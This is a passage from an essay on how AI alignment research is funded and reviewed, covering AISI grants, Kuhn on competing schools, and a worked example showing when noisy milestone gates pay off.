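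Separate grants also leave a field subject to its funders' interests. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, Anthropic is another funder, and the guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. The grants don't guarantee more time than a fixed-term programme either. AISI expected to open another round in summer 2026, but its publication *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who needs more time than one grant allows will have to find the money elsewhere.

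### The case for gates in an unsettled field

A field that can't agree on how to test its ideas may never abandon any of them. Optics had competing schools for about two thousand years, and leaving them free to explore did not settle the argument. Even after Franklin's work on electricity, some of his opponents never changed their minds. Kuhn quotes Franklin's remark that his rival Nollet lived to see himself nearly the last of his sect. If alignment researchers keep every approach until its supporters retire, much of the money will go to ideas that the field should have abandoned.

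Slow review is also a problem when AI is changing so quickly. Sparse autoencoders went from a promising solution to the centre of a crisis in about three years, less time than many ARPA programmes last. An agency that had started a four-year programme on them in 2023, with no review before the end, would still be paying for it now. Dalrymple's planned machine-learning team lost most of its purpose before it was set up.

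Interpretability researchers already disagree about this. Supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability want to measure progress by whether it helps with practical safety tasks. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this makes interpretability compete with simpler methods that don't have its overhead. Research then survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. Someone who needs to detect harmful requests today should use the simpler method, but losing the comparison doesn't show that a research method will never explain how a model works.

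Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", which suggests that milestones can be useful even if an agency doesn't rely on them to decide which projects to cut. The agency can require each team to make a definite prediction by a set date and publish whether it came true, and decide separately whether to continue the project. Others can then learn from the team's mistakes, and a manager can't quietly forget them.

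An agency can also make up for a noisy test by spending the savings on new projects. In the earlier illustration, the test stops 56 projects and leaves 12 of the 20 promising ones. If the agency replaces all 56 with projects of the same average quality as the original group, about 11 of the new ones will be promising, for a total of about 23. So even a poor test can be worth using if there are good replacements and enough time for them to work.

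The gain disappears if the replacements start too late. If each new project can do only half as much as the one it replaced, the 11 promising newcomers count as only between five and six, and the total falls below 18. The noisy gate raises the total only if newcomers can do at least 71 per cent as much. A clear gate still raises it, to nearly 23, when they can do only half as much. Replacements may also be weaker than the original teams, since an agency usually funds the best applicants first.

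AISI received 800 applications, so there are probably plenty of people to fund, though the number doesn't show how many have good ideas. The larger problem for a fixed-term programme is time. Early tests of alignment research are likely to be the noisiest, and by the time they improve, the end date may be too close to replace the teams that fail. A cybersecurity team that joins Safeguarded AI in spring 2027, for example, will have only about eight months before the projects end.
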